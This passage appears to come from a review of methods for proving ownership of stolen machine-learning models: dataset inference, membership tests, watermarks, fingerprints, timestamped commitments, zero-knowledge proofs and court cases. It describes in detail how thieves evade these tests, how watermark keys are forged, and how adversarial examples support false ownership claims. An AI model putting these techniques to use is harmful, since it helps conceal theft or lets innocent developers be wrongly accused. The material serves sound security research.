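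| Copy fine-tuned on surrogate data | Weights | 10⁻²⁷ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Imitation trained on synthetic inputs | Weights | 10⁻² | 10⁻² | 10⁻³ |
| Imitation trained on the source model's labels | Query access | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻³ |
| Different architecture trained on the owner's data | Training data | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻² |
| Independent model | Nothing | 0.68 | 1 | 10⁻¹ |

For most kinds of theft, revealing 20 to 40 examples was enough to bring the p-value below 0.01. Maini and colleagues summarize their results as more than 99% confidence with 50 examples. Fine-tuning, which can remove some watermarks, did little to hide a copy. A thief with the weights hid the copy better by distilling it into a new model, but this takes more work.

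On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the researchers tested only theft of the data. They treated one network as the owner's and two others, AlexNet and Inception V3, as suspects. With 10 examples, both suspects had p-values of about 10⁻³ or less, but their makers had stolen nothing and had used ImageNet because it is a public benchmark. Dataset inference detects shared training data, so the owner has to show separately that the suspect had no right to use it.

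Even a partial overlap in training data can trigger the test. The p-value was 0.008 when a rival added 30% of the owner's SVHN images to its own training set, and 0.31 when there was no overlap.

### False claims against independent models

A low p-value does not prove that theft caused the difference between the two groups of examples.

Szyller and colleagues found a weakness in the original comparison. The independent model had been trained on the same images that the test used as fresh examples, so it was probably more confident on those images than on the owner's. This made a false claim of theft less likely.

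They ran a fairer experiment by splitting the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images at random into two halves. The owner trained a model on one half, and an independent developer trained a model on the other. With 10 revealed examples, the test gave the independent model a p-value of about 10⁻⁸, so the owner would have confidently accused an innocent developer. On CIFAR-100 the p-value was about 10⁻². Revealing more examples made the false claim look stronger. Using a larger scoring network and training it on more data did not solve the problem.

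Szyller and colleagues argue that models trained on similar data have similar decision boundaries. That would explain why the two models resemble each other, but not why the independent model, which had seen neither group of test images, responded differently to them. If both groups were random samples from the same pool, its responses should be similar for both. An owner can guard against hidden differences between the groups by setting aside a random part of the data before training and using it later as the fresh examples. The owner should also try the test on several models known to be independent before accusing anyone.

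The problem could easily arise in business. Szyller and colleagues give the example of two companies that buy data from the same vendor, which generates separate but statistically identical records for each customer.

### Evading dataset inference

A thief can also try to make training examples hard to tell from fresh ones. Szyller and colleagues did this with *adversarial training*, which replaces each training image with a slightly altered version chosen to fool the model. The model learns to give the same answer in a wider area around every image, which hides the small extra distance that identifies the training examples.

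In this experiment, the thief stole the owner's data and trained a new model on it. The test no longer detected the theft, with p-values of 0.15 on CIFAR-10 and 0.43 on CIFAR-100. But accuracy fell from 92% to 86% on CIFAR-10 and from 73% to 60% on CIFAR-100. Adding more noise during Blind Walk did not help the verifier.

A thief who has only the weights may lack the data for adversarial training. The thief could distil the stolen model using surrogate data and then adversarially train the distilled model. Szyller and colleagues did not test this, however, and they say that their findings on evasion do not apply to white-box theft.

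Each dataset inference test reveals some of the owner's private training examples to the person running the suspect model. A hospital, for instance, may not be allowed to send patient records to a suspected thief. Cryptographic methods could hide the examples, but the suspect would have to install the necessary software.

### Testing with the most memorable examples

Hu and colleagues wanted to reveal fewer examples and send fewer queries. Their method, VeriDIP, replaces the distances with membership inference. The verifier sends each example to the suspect model once and records the probability it gives to the correct label. The fingerprint is the share of training examples that the membership test flags minus the share of fresh examples it flags. An independent model should score about zero.

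Most training examples leave only a faint trace, so VeriDIP looks for the exceptions. The owner trains 100 extra models, each on a random half of the data, and calculates for each example *z*

η(*z*) = error on *z* without *z* in the training set / error on *z* with *z* in the training set.

If the error is 0.5 for models that never saw an example and 0.01 for models that did, η is 50. The owner keeps the examples with the highest η to test suspect models.

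On CIFAR-10 and a collection of clothing images, identifying every stolen copy at the 1% level took five such examples, compared with 15 to 185 randomly chosen ones. With 10 examples, VeriDIP needed 10 queries, while dataset inference needed at least 10,000, so a thief who watches for unusual traffic would be less likely to notice VeriDIP. But VeriDIP needs the service to return probabilities, while Blind Walk needs only labels.

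Hu and colleagues also tested models trained on census and health records. These models were only about one percentage point more accurate on their training data than on new data, so they had memorized little. The better of two membership tests needed 5 to 125 of the most memorable records to identify a stolen model, and the simpler one failed on the census data. Independent models, including some trained on separate data from the same source as the owner's, did not trigger false claims of theft.

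Fine-tuned copies were often even easier to detect than the original model. But the thief in these experiments had 40% of the training set, and Hu and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning reinforced the model's memorization of some training examples. A thief who fine-tuned the copy on other data would avoid this effect.

The study also answered a question about *differential privacy* that Maini and colleagues had left open. This training method limits how much any single record can affect the model. A number ε sets the limit, with smaller values giving more privacy. At ε = 0.1, VeriDIP could not identify any of the models, but the CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy fell from about 87% to 77%. At ε = 0.5, the classifier was still 84% accurate, and five examples were again enough to identify the original and its distilled copies.

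### A secret evidence set

Jiang and colleagues apply the same idea to *diffusion models*, which create images by removing noise step by step. The owner chooses some of the training images as an *evidence set* and never discloses which ones. The thief has the weights and perhaps similar images, but not the evidence set. The verifier, such as a court's expert, has white-box access to the source model, the suspect model and several public reference models.

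The method, called MiO, measures how well a model restores a noisy image. The verifier mixes an image *x* with random noise *e*,

*x*′ = √*a* × *x* + √(1 − *a*) × *e*,

where *a* sets how much of the original remains. The model estimates the noise, the verifier subtracts the estimate, and the average squared difference between the result and *x* is the error. Diffusion models usually restore their training images more accurately than other images. The verifier repeats the measurement at 50 random noise levels and uses the 25th percentile of the errors as the image's score.

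Some images are easier to restore than others, so 50 small networks learn from images outside the training set what score to expect for each image. An evidence image counts as a hit if the suspect model's score is so low that only one unseen image in a thousand should reach it. The owner's claim has to pass two tests:

- The suspect model must produce so many hits that chance would explain them less than once in a million times.
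- The source model must restore the evidence images much better than every reference model does. The average difference in scores has to be more than twice its standard deviation, with a p-value below 10⁻⁶.

With an evidence set of 5,000 images, an unrelated model should produce about 5 hits, and 20 would be enough to pass the first test. The source model trained on CIFAR-10 recognized about 75% of its training images at this setting, so an unchanged copy should produce thousands of hits.

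The one-in-a-million figure depends on the expected scores being right. If an unrelated model reached the limit on 1% of the images instead of 0.1%, it would produce about 50 hits and the owner would make a false claim. Jiang and colleagues did not run the first test on an independently trained suspect model, so the actual rate of false claims is unknown.

The second test compares only the source model with the references, so it provides no evidence about the suspect. For models trained from scratch, the difference was 16 to 87 standard deviations. For versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion that the researchers had fine-tuned on 1,000 photographs, the difference from related models was only 2.4 to 2.7 standard deviations, barely above the limit.

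The reference model for CIFAR-10 is also doubtful. The researchers used a Google model that had learned from CIFAR-10, so it had probably seen the evidence images. The source model still beat it by 23.9 standard deviations. Much of the gap must then come from something other than the evidence set, such as a difference in how the two models were built or trained.

MiO still worked well after small changes to stolen weights. Its AUC for telling training images from other images was 0.982 for the CIFAR-10 source model and at least 0.976 after 500 steps of fine-tuning or after adding random noise to the weights. Setting up the expected scores took about 100 hours on one GPU, but the owner can reuse them, and each check took about 11 minutes.

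Distillation defeated the method. The thief generated 50,000 images with the stolen model and trained a new model on them. The AUC fell to 0.492, no better than guessing, and the owner's claim failed under MiO. The new model had not been trained on the evidence images, and the generated images did not transfer enough of what the stolen model had memorized from them.

### Membership tests as legal evidence

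Several papers from 2026 question whether membership tests are reliable enough for a court. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) considers a dispute in which an author claims a company trained a language model on a particular text. The company may have reworded the text before training, and the judge cannot see the training data.

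The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion weights on five collections of text, using either the originals or versions that another model had reworded. They then ran eight membership tests with the original texts. Rewording lowered the average AUC from 0.66–0.69 to 0.56–0.60. The AUC of the best test, which compares the suspect model with a second language model, fell from 0.84–0.92 to 0.67–0.75. On average, the models trained on reworded text answered questions about the material at least as well as those trained on the originals. These figures come from fine-tuning a small set of added weights. When the researchers fine-tuned the whole model, some tests still detected training on reworded text fairly well, with an AUC of 0.7 to 0.8.

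Ertan and colleagues conclude that membership tests are not sufficient evidence. However, a thief who copies finished weights cannot reword the data the owner has already trained on. Ownership tests also combine evidence from many examples instead of one text, and Ertan and colleagues treat dataset inference as a separate question.

Other objections apply more directly to stolen models. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) warns that a model may appear to have been trained on a record because it was trained on a near-copy. An owner whose data contains widely copied text or images could therefore accuse an innocent developer. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study of the open language model OLMo 2, found that differences in subject or style can look like signs of membership, and stresses that dataset inference needs fresh examples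 that closely match the suspected training data. *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that a negative result does not prove that an example was absent from the training data.

*Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes planting evidence before training by adding inconspicuous marked passages that an independent developer would be unlikely to have. In one simulated case, a positive result was 73 times as likely if the model had learned from the marked data as if it had not. A judge who first gave the accusation a 1% chance of being true would then give it about 42%, which is still far from proof. The method has been tried only in simulations, not on real language models.

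### If the data leaks with the weights

These tests all assume that the thief does not have the training data. That assumption fails if an intruder gets both the model and its training data from the same storage bucket. The tests may still detect that a suspect model learned from the owner's data, but they can no longer show whose data it was or how the suspect got the model.

With dataset inference, the thief can present the same examples as their own private data and get the same low p-value. They can also use the data to train a model that evades the test, with the loss of accuracy that Szyller and colleagues measured. VeriDIP still detected copies when the thief had 40% of the data. But a thief with all of it could repeat the owner's search for the most memorable examples and then train the model to make less confident predictions on them. Hu and colleagues did not test this attack.

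Jiang and colleagues argue that MiO would survive a leak because the thief would not know which images form the evidence set. For CIFAR-10, the chance of guessing the right 5,000 images out of 50,000 is less than 0.1⁵⁰⁰⁰. But the thief does not need to identify those images. The source model learned from all 50,000, so the thief can use any other 5,000 to claim the model, or try to weaken the model's memory of the whole training set at once.

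A leak also makes it harder to tell what the suspect stole. A model trained from scratch on the leaked data would fail the same tests as a model with copied weights. If the verifier can read the weights of both the suspect's model and the original, comparing them can show which kind of theft occurred.

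## False ownership claims and the rules of verification

Ownership tests protect owners against thieves, but a dishonest claimant can also use them to accuse an innocent developer or the real owner. Anyone who can read a model's weights, such as a cloud platform, a licensed user or a thief, can look for a key that happens to fit the model and present it as a watermark embedded earlier. Some false claims don't require access to the accused model.

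### What a claimant commits to

*False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) fits 16 published ownership tests into one general scheme. The scheme covers tests that send a model chosen inputs and examine its answers, but not watermarks that a verifier reads from the weights.

Before any dispute, the claimant prepares a set of inputs and the expected answer to each. They then publish a cryptographic commitment to their identity, their model, the inputs and the answers, with a timestamp that others can check. When the claimant accuses someone, the verifier checks four things:

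1. The claimant's own model gives the expected answers.
2. The suspect model gives them too.
3. The commitment matches what the claimant has now revealed.
4. The claimant's timestamp is earlier than the suspect's, if the suspect has one.

The share of answers that match must exceed a threshold. A lenient verifier trains several independent models and uses the highest share among them as the threshold. A strict verifier makes several copies of a model and uses the lowest share among the copies. Liu and colleagues consider an average over the two kinds of model the most sensible choice.

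These rules defeat a thief who invents evidence after the owner's release, because the thief's timestamp comes too late. Liu and colleagues asked whether a claimant could still succeed in claiming ownership of a model created after the claimant made the commitment.

### Accusing a model that nobody copied

Suppose a claimant alters a photograph of a cat so slightly that people still see a cat, but the claimant's classifier labels it "dog". Such an input is an *adversarial example*. Many adversarial examples are *transferable*, meaning that other models trained for the same task also misclassify them. The claimant commits to the altered photograph with the label "dog". A year later, a rival trains a model on its own photographs, and that model also labels the altered photograph "dog". With 100 such photographs, the rival's model seems to carry the claimant's mark.

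To find examples that transfer well, the claimant trains *n* extra models and looks for changes that fool all of them. For an altered image *x*′ whose true label is *y*, the claimant maximizes

L(*F*(*x*′), *y*) + (1/*n*) × Σ L(*F*ᵢ(*x*′), *y*),

where *F* is the claimant's model, the *F*ᵢ are the extra models and L is the error. In the experiments, the search took 100 steps and changed no pixel by more than 16 levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

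Honest owners sometimes run almost the same search. A fingerprint by Lukas and colleagues uses adversarial examples that fool copies of the source model but not independent models. A dishonest claimant leaves out the requirement that the examples not fool independent models, and none of the four checks detects the omission.

Liu and colleagues attacked six schemes, including Lukas's fingerprint, Adi and colleagues' trigger set and dataset inference. The other three were:

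- EWE, which ties its trigger inputs to features the model needs for ordinary inputs.
- A "blind" watermark, whose trigger images look almost like ordinary ones.
- *DAWN* (2019), in which a service deliberately answers a few of each customer's queries wrongly, so that a model trained on the answers learns the errors.

The table shows the percentage of matching answers for five of the schemes. The suspect models were Amazon's commercial image service Rekognition and an independent CIFAR-10 classifier with a different architecture and different training images.

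| Scheme | CIFAR-10: average / strict threshold | CIFAR-10: false claim | Rekognition: average / strict threshold | Rekognition: false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adi's trigger set | 29 / 48 | 94 | 42 / 59 | 68 |
| EWE | 33 / 64 | 69 | 3 / 2 | 68 |
| Blind watermark | 62 / 100 | 94 | 56 / 56 | 68 |
| DAWN | 39 / 76 | 69 | 26 / 45 | 68 |
| Lukas's fingerprint | 58 / 87 | 94 | 29 / 36 | 68 |

Every false claim passed the average threshold on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Liu and colleagues write that only the blind watermark resisted the attack at the strict threshold, but in their CIFAR-10 results DAWN did too. The blind watermark's strict threshold was 100%, so a thief could fall below it by changing a single answer.

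If the owner of a trigger set with 100 inputs and 10 classes draws the labels at random, an unrelated model should match at least 28 of them less than once in a million times. This attack reached 94 matches because the dishonest claimant chose images and labels that fit each other.

The result against Amazon is less convincing. That test had only two possible labels, so an unrelated model would match about half of a set of randomly drawn labels. At the same one-in-a-million standard, the verifier would require 74 matches and reject the claim. But some real copies matched only 59% of Adi's triggers, so a verifier who applied that standard would also reject valid claims.

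Dataset inference was just as vulnerable. The claimant moved their own training images further from the decision boundary before committing to them, and independent models then also appeared unusually confident on those images. Rekognition scored 0 out of 100 in an honest test, which indicated no shared training data, but 99.9 in the manipulated test.

For CIFAR-10, the attack took about three hours on one GPU, mostly to train the ten extra models. The claimant's model can be less accurate than the suspect model. One with 75% accuracy passed the average thresholds against a model with 86%. But the claimant needs data similar to the suspect model's training data, and Liu and colleagues did not test false claims against models trained on rare or private data.

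*FIT-Print* (2025) finds the same weakness in three fingerprinting methods that measure the distance between models. After the attack, independent models looked about as close to the claimant's model as real copies did. The paper proposes a *targeted* fingerprint as a defence, which should make false claims harder because adversarial examples aimed at one particular wrong answer transfer less easily.

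### Defences against false claims

A verifier can try the claimant's inputs on other independent models. If those models also give the expected answers, the inputs prove nothing and the verifier can reject the claim. Liu and colleagues suggest that the verifier train these models, which takes several training runs for each kind of task. For language models, a verifier could use models that other companies have published. A claimant might submit many claims to learn how the verifier's models behave, then design inputs that fool the suspect model but not the verifier's models. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the number of claims or making them expensive.

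The verifier can also choose the inputs. With a fingerprint such as IPGuard, the verifier can do this once a dispute arises, because it needs only the claimant's model, which the commitment has already fixed. With a trigger set, the verifier has to choose them before the owner finishes training, so owners would need a verifier for every model they deploy, although few models lead to a dispute. To reduce the verifier's work, the owner could choose the images and the verifier could then draw the labels at random, which would make the 28-match calculation valid again.

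This defence does not work for dataset inference, because the claimant can manipulate the training data in advance. Nor does it work for DAWN, whose trigger inputs come from customers. Customers could sign their queries so that the claimant cannot alter them later, but the claimant could still ask a friendly customer to send adversarial inputs.

*Verifiable computation*, which lets someone prove that they ran a program correctly, helps less. The creator of a trigger set can pick adversarial images before the program starts. For a fingerprint, the proof would have to cover the training of the claimant's model, which Liu and colleagues think would take far too much computation.

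Adversarial training would give innocent developers only limited protection against false claims. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the false claim's match from 94.3% to 32.5%, but this is still above the average threshold of 29% for Adi's trigger set, so the developer would lose. It also reduced the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%, and such training takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training. A claimant can also make larger changes to the images, although a verifier might notice them.

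### Forged keys and second marks

In an *ambiguity attack*, the claimant produces a second, equally convincing mark for a model that someone else owns, so the verifier cannot tell whose model it is. *FedSOV* (2023) traces the idea to image watermarking.

Uchida's watermark is easy to forge in this way. The verifier reads each bit from the sign of a sum, Σᵢ *X*ⱼᵢ*w*ᵢ, and a forger who has the weights knows *w*. The forger chooses any message, draws each row of a new matrix at random, and multiplies a row by −1 if its sum has the wrong sign. Suppose *w* is (3, −2) and the forger wants the first bit to be 0. The random row (2, 1) gives 4, which means 1, so the forger uses (−2, −1) instead, which gives −4. The finished matrix produces the whole message without error and requires no change to the weights.

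*Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification* (2019) tested forgery on two kinds of watermark, one of them a trigger set. The forged marks were detected 100% of the time, and making them took little computing and none of the original training data. After the models were fine-tuned for other tasks, the real and forged trigger images both worked much less well, but the forged ones did slightly better. A verifier therefore cannot identify the owner by comparing the strength of the marks.

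A thief can also remove the owner's mark before forging a new one. *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) tests this attack, in which the thief forges the new mark by altering images until the model gives the answers the thief wants. The thief can then claim that the model gives the expected answers only for the thief's own trigger set.

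MeMark, by Riaño and colleagues, watermarks *spiking neural networks*, in which a neuron builds up a charge over time and fires when the charge reaches a threshold. The key consists of a secret input, a list of pairs of neurons and time steps, and one bit for each pair. The bit is 1 if the neuron's charge has reached the threshold at that time step and 0 otherwise.

A forger can run an input through someone else's model, see which neurons are above the threshold, and write a key to match. Riaño and colleagues did this with an unmarked model and matched all 32 bits, while a random key matched 13. When the forger could change the input but not the neurons or bits, 18 bits matched, fewer than the 22 needed for a valid claim. MeMark can also put a second message in the model's outputs, and the researchers forged all 32 bits of that message too.

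Guo and colleagues propose settling rival ownership claims by asking each side for an unmarked original and a version that carries only its own mark. A thief who adds a mark to the stolen model has a version with two marks. If the thief subtracts a forged mark from the stolen model to create a false "original", that original still contains the owner's mark. But the owner's true original is usually very similar to the released model, so it may also match a key that the thief fitted to the released model. Each side's original would then contain the other side's mark.

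This rule also carries a risk for the owner. Riaño and colleagues tested an attacker who had the model from just before the owner added MeMark. Restoring only the 0.1% of weights that had changed most raised the share of misread bits from 12% to 25%, with almost no effect on the model's performance. An owner should therefore show the unmarked original only to a verifier who will keep it secret.

Verification methods that include a trained network give a forger more to adjust. In *Revisiting Black-Box Model Ownership Verification through Information Theory*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue for a fixed rule that needs no training. Their test uses a secret key to divide a service's lower-ranked answers into two groups, then averages the probabilities in each group. A forger cannot train this rule to fit a model, but can still try different keys.

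### Committing to a key before release

Riaño and colleagues therefore require the owner to publish a commitment before releasing the model. They use SHA-256, a standard *hash function* that turns any file into a 256-bit number. Even a tiny change to the file gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. The commitment is

*c* = H(tag ‖ key ‖ owner ‖ release ‖ H(model file)),

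where H is the hash function, the tag is a fixed label for this kind of commitment, and ‖ means joining the parts together. The owner also records the length of the key and of the two names. Otherwise, key 12 with owner 3 and key 1 with owner 23 would both give the string 123.

In practice, the process might go like this:

1. On 1 March, the owner hashes the marked model's file, computes *c* and sends it to an independent timestamp service.
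2. On 10 March, the owner releases the model. Nobody can work out the key from *c*, because the key contains at least 128 random bits.
3. In June, the owner finds a fine-tuned copy and gives the verifier the key, the two names and the original model file.
4. The verifier recomputes *c*, compares it with the number from 1 March, and uses the key to look for the mark in the suspect model.

The suspect's file has a different hash because fine-tuning has changed the weights. This does not matter, because the commitment only records what the owner had on 1 March, and the watermark connects that model to the suspect's. A forger who fits a key to the model after 10 March has a later timestamp than the owner's.

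Owners have been slow to adopt such commitments. DAWN proposed in 2019 that the owner register each watermark together with a hash of the model. Liu and colleagues found that most other schemes did not mention timestamps, and in 2023 they knew of no existing model with a timestamp. Without timestamps, a claimant can query the suspect model first and build inputs that fool only that model, so testing those inputs on other independent models would not expose the fraud.

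A forger can also try many keys. *SSL-WM* (2022) suggests deriving the trigger pattern from a hash of the owner's name and a secret key, so that a forger cannot design the pattern freely. But the forger can still change the secret key and try again. A little over a thousand tries should be enough if the verifier accepts 45 matching bits out of 64, as *HDMark* does, while a threshold of 60 would require about 27 trillion.

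Timestamps only partly solve this problem, because a claimant can register many keys in advance. The largest MeMark test required 51 of 64 bits to match, and none of 30,000 random keys passed. If each bit matches by chance half the time, a random key passes about once in a million tries. A claimant who registered a million keys would have about a 60% chance that at least one of them passed on a given unrelated model. A timestamp service could prevent this by recording who submits each commitment and limiting the number per model.

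A timestamp proves that someone had a file and a key by a certain date, but not that they trained the model. An employee or intruder who copies the weights before the owner makes a commitment can register them first, and so can a cloud platform that receives the model before its public release. Owners should therefore make the commitment before they upload the weights anywhere, which may be well before release. If a thief registers first, the watermark cannot settle the dispute. When Riaño and colleagues added a second key to a marked model, the first mark survived, so both claimants would pass the test.

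*Proof-of-learning*, a method by Jia and colleagues, directly addresses where a model came from. The owner saves intermediate versions of the model during training, along with the data used between them, so that a verifier can repeat the steps. Liu and colleagues point out that this works only if the suspect model is identical to the owner's, and that a thief willing to use as much computation as the owner could also produce a valid record. Researchers later found a way to forge such a record with less computation than the original training required. Training records may still help a court decide between two people with the same file, but they are not conclusive.

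### A registry of models

Suspects rarely hand over their weights voluntarily, so *MOVE* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) proposes an official arbitration institute where companies would register every commercial model under a code computed from its files. In a dispute, the institute could demand the file that matches the registered code and examine the weights.

They give MD5 as an example of such a code, but MD5 is an old hash function, and attackers can create two different files with the same code. A dishonest company could register one file and hand over the other. SHA-256 would prevent this. The company could also register one model and run another on its servers, so the institute should run the same inputs through the registered model and the live service and compare the answers.

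The registry would hold only hashes, but the institute's staff could read the weights of any model they inspected, so owners would have to trust the staff as they trust a cloud platform.

### Proofs that keep the key secret

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets an owner prove that a mark is present without revealing the key. Adi and colleagues outlined such a proof for trigger sets. In *ZKROWNN*, Sheybani, Ghodsi and colleagues (2023) built one for DeepSigns, a watermark that the verifier reads from a network's internal signals.

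The owner writes the whole test as a fixed calculation that runs the model on the secret inputs as far as the marked layer, averages the signals, extracts the bits and counts the errors. A trusted party creates one key for making proofs about this calculation and another for checking them. The owner then produces a short proof that the calculation succeeds with their secret inputs and message, and anyone with the checking key can verify it.

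Sheybani and colleagues measured the cost for two small image classifiers, each with a 32-bit mark in its first hidden layer.

| | MNIST network | CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|
| One-time setup | 68 seconds | 32 seconds |
| Making the proof | 45 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Key for making proofs | 280 MB | 117 MB |
| Key for checking proofs | 16 MB | 35 KB |
| Size of the proof | 127 bytes | 127 bytes |
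| Checking the proof | 29 milliseconds | 1 millisecond |

The MNIST network has only about 670,000 weights, while a language model has billions. The proof takes more computation when the mark is in a deeper layer, and the trusted party has to repeat the setup whenever the calculation changes.

ZKROWNN's proof takes the model as a public input and keeps only the owner's inputs, message and decoding matrix secret. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) incorrectly describes the proof as revealing nothing about the model beyond the validity of the claim. Because the model is public, ZKROWNN suits cases where the suspect model's weights are already public, but it does not help a verifier who has no access to them.

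ZKROWNN also assumes that the owner follows the procedure honestly. The proof shows that the claimant knows a key that works, but a forged key works too. To rule out forged keys, the proof would also have to show that the secret key is the one in a commitment made before the model's release.

*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to prove that a hash of a model's fingerprint comes from its private weights without revealing them. Similar fingerprints produce similar hashes, so a suspect could take part in a comparison without handing over the model. But the verifier would still need to know that the weights used in the proof were those of the model running in the disputed service.

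### Evidence in court

In a Chinese case, judges compared two companies' models directly. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, had trained a model that turns users' photos and videos into animated characters. It accused the company Yiruike of using the model's architecture and weights in the B612 app. According to National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025), the court found that the two models were highly identical in architecture and in the data of their convolutional layers, which are made up of filters. Yiruike offered no evidence of substantial differences, and on 31 March 2025 the court upheld the judgment against it.

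This was reasonable evidence of copying. A shared public ancestor could also explain such a match, but the defendant is usually in the best position to show that.

In September 2025, China's Supreme People's Court included a case on AI model weights in a list of examples meant to make lower courts' decisions more consistent, according to China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025). The court in that case protected the model under China's law against unfair competition, not under copyright.

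American AI companies often rely on trade-secret law, partly because they have few other legal protections for their technology, lawyers told Law360 for *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*. But a claimant must allege specific facts before a court will consider technical evidence. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that a California federal judge dismissed xAI's amended complaint without letting the company amend it again, because it had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees.

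That dispute was about confidential information and former employees, not a comparison of two models. An owner who suspects a rival of copying its weights could gather more specific evidence by querying the rival's service. Li and colleagues recommend such a test as a first step, before an arbitrator demands the model's files.
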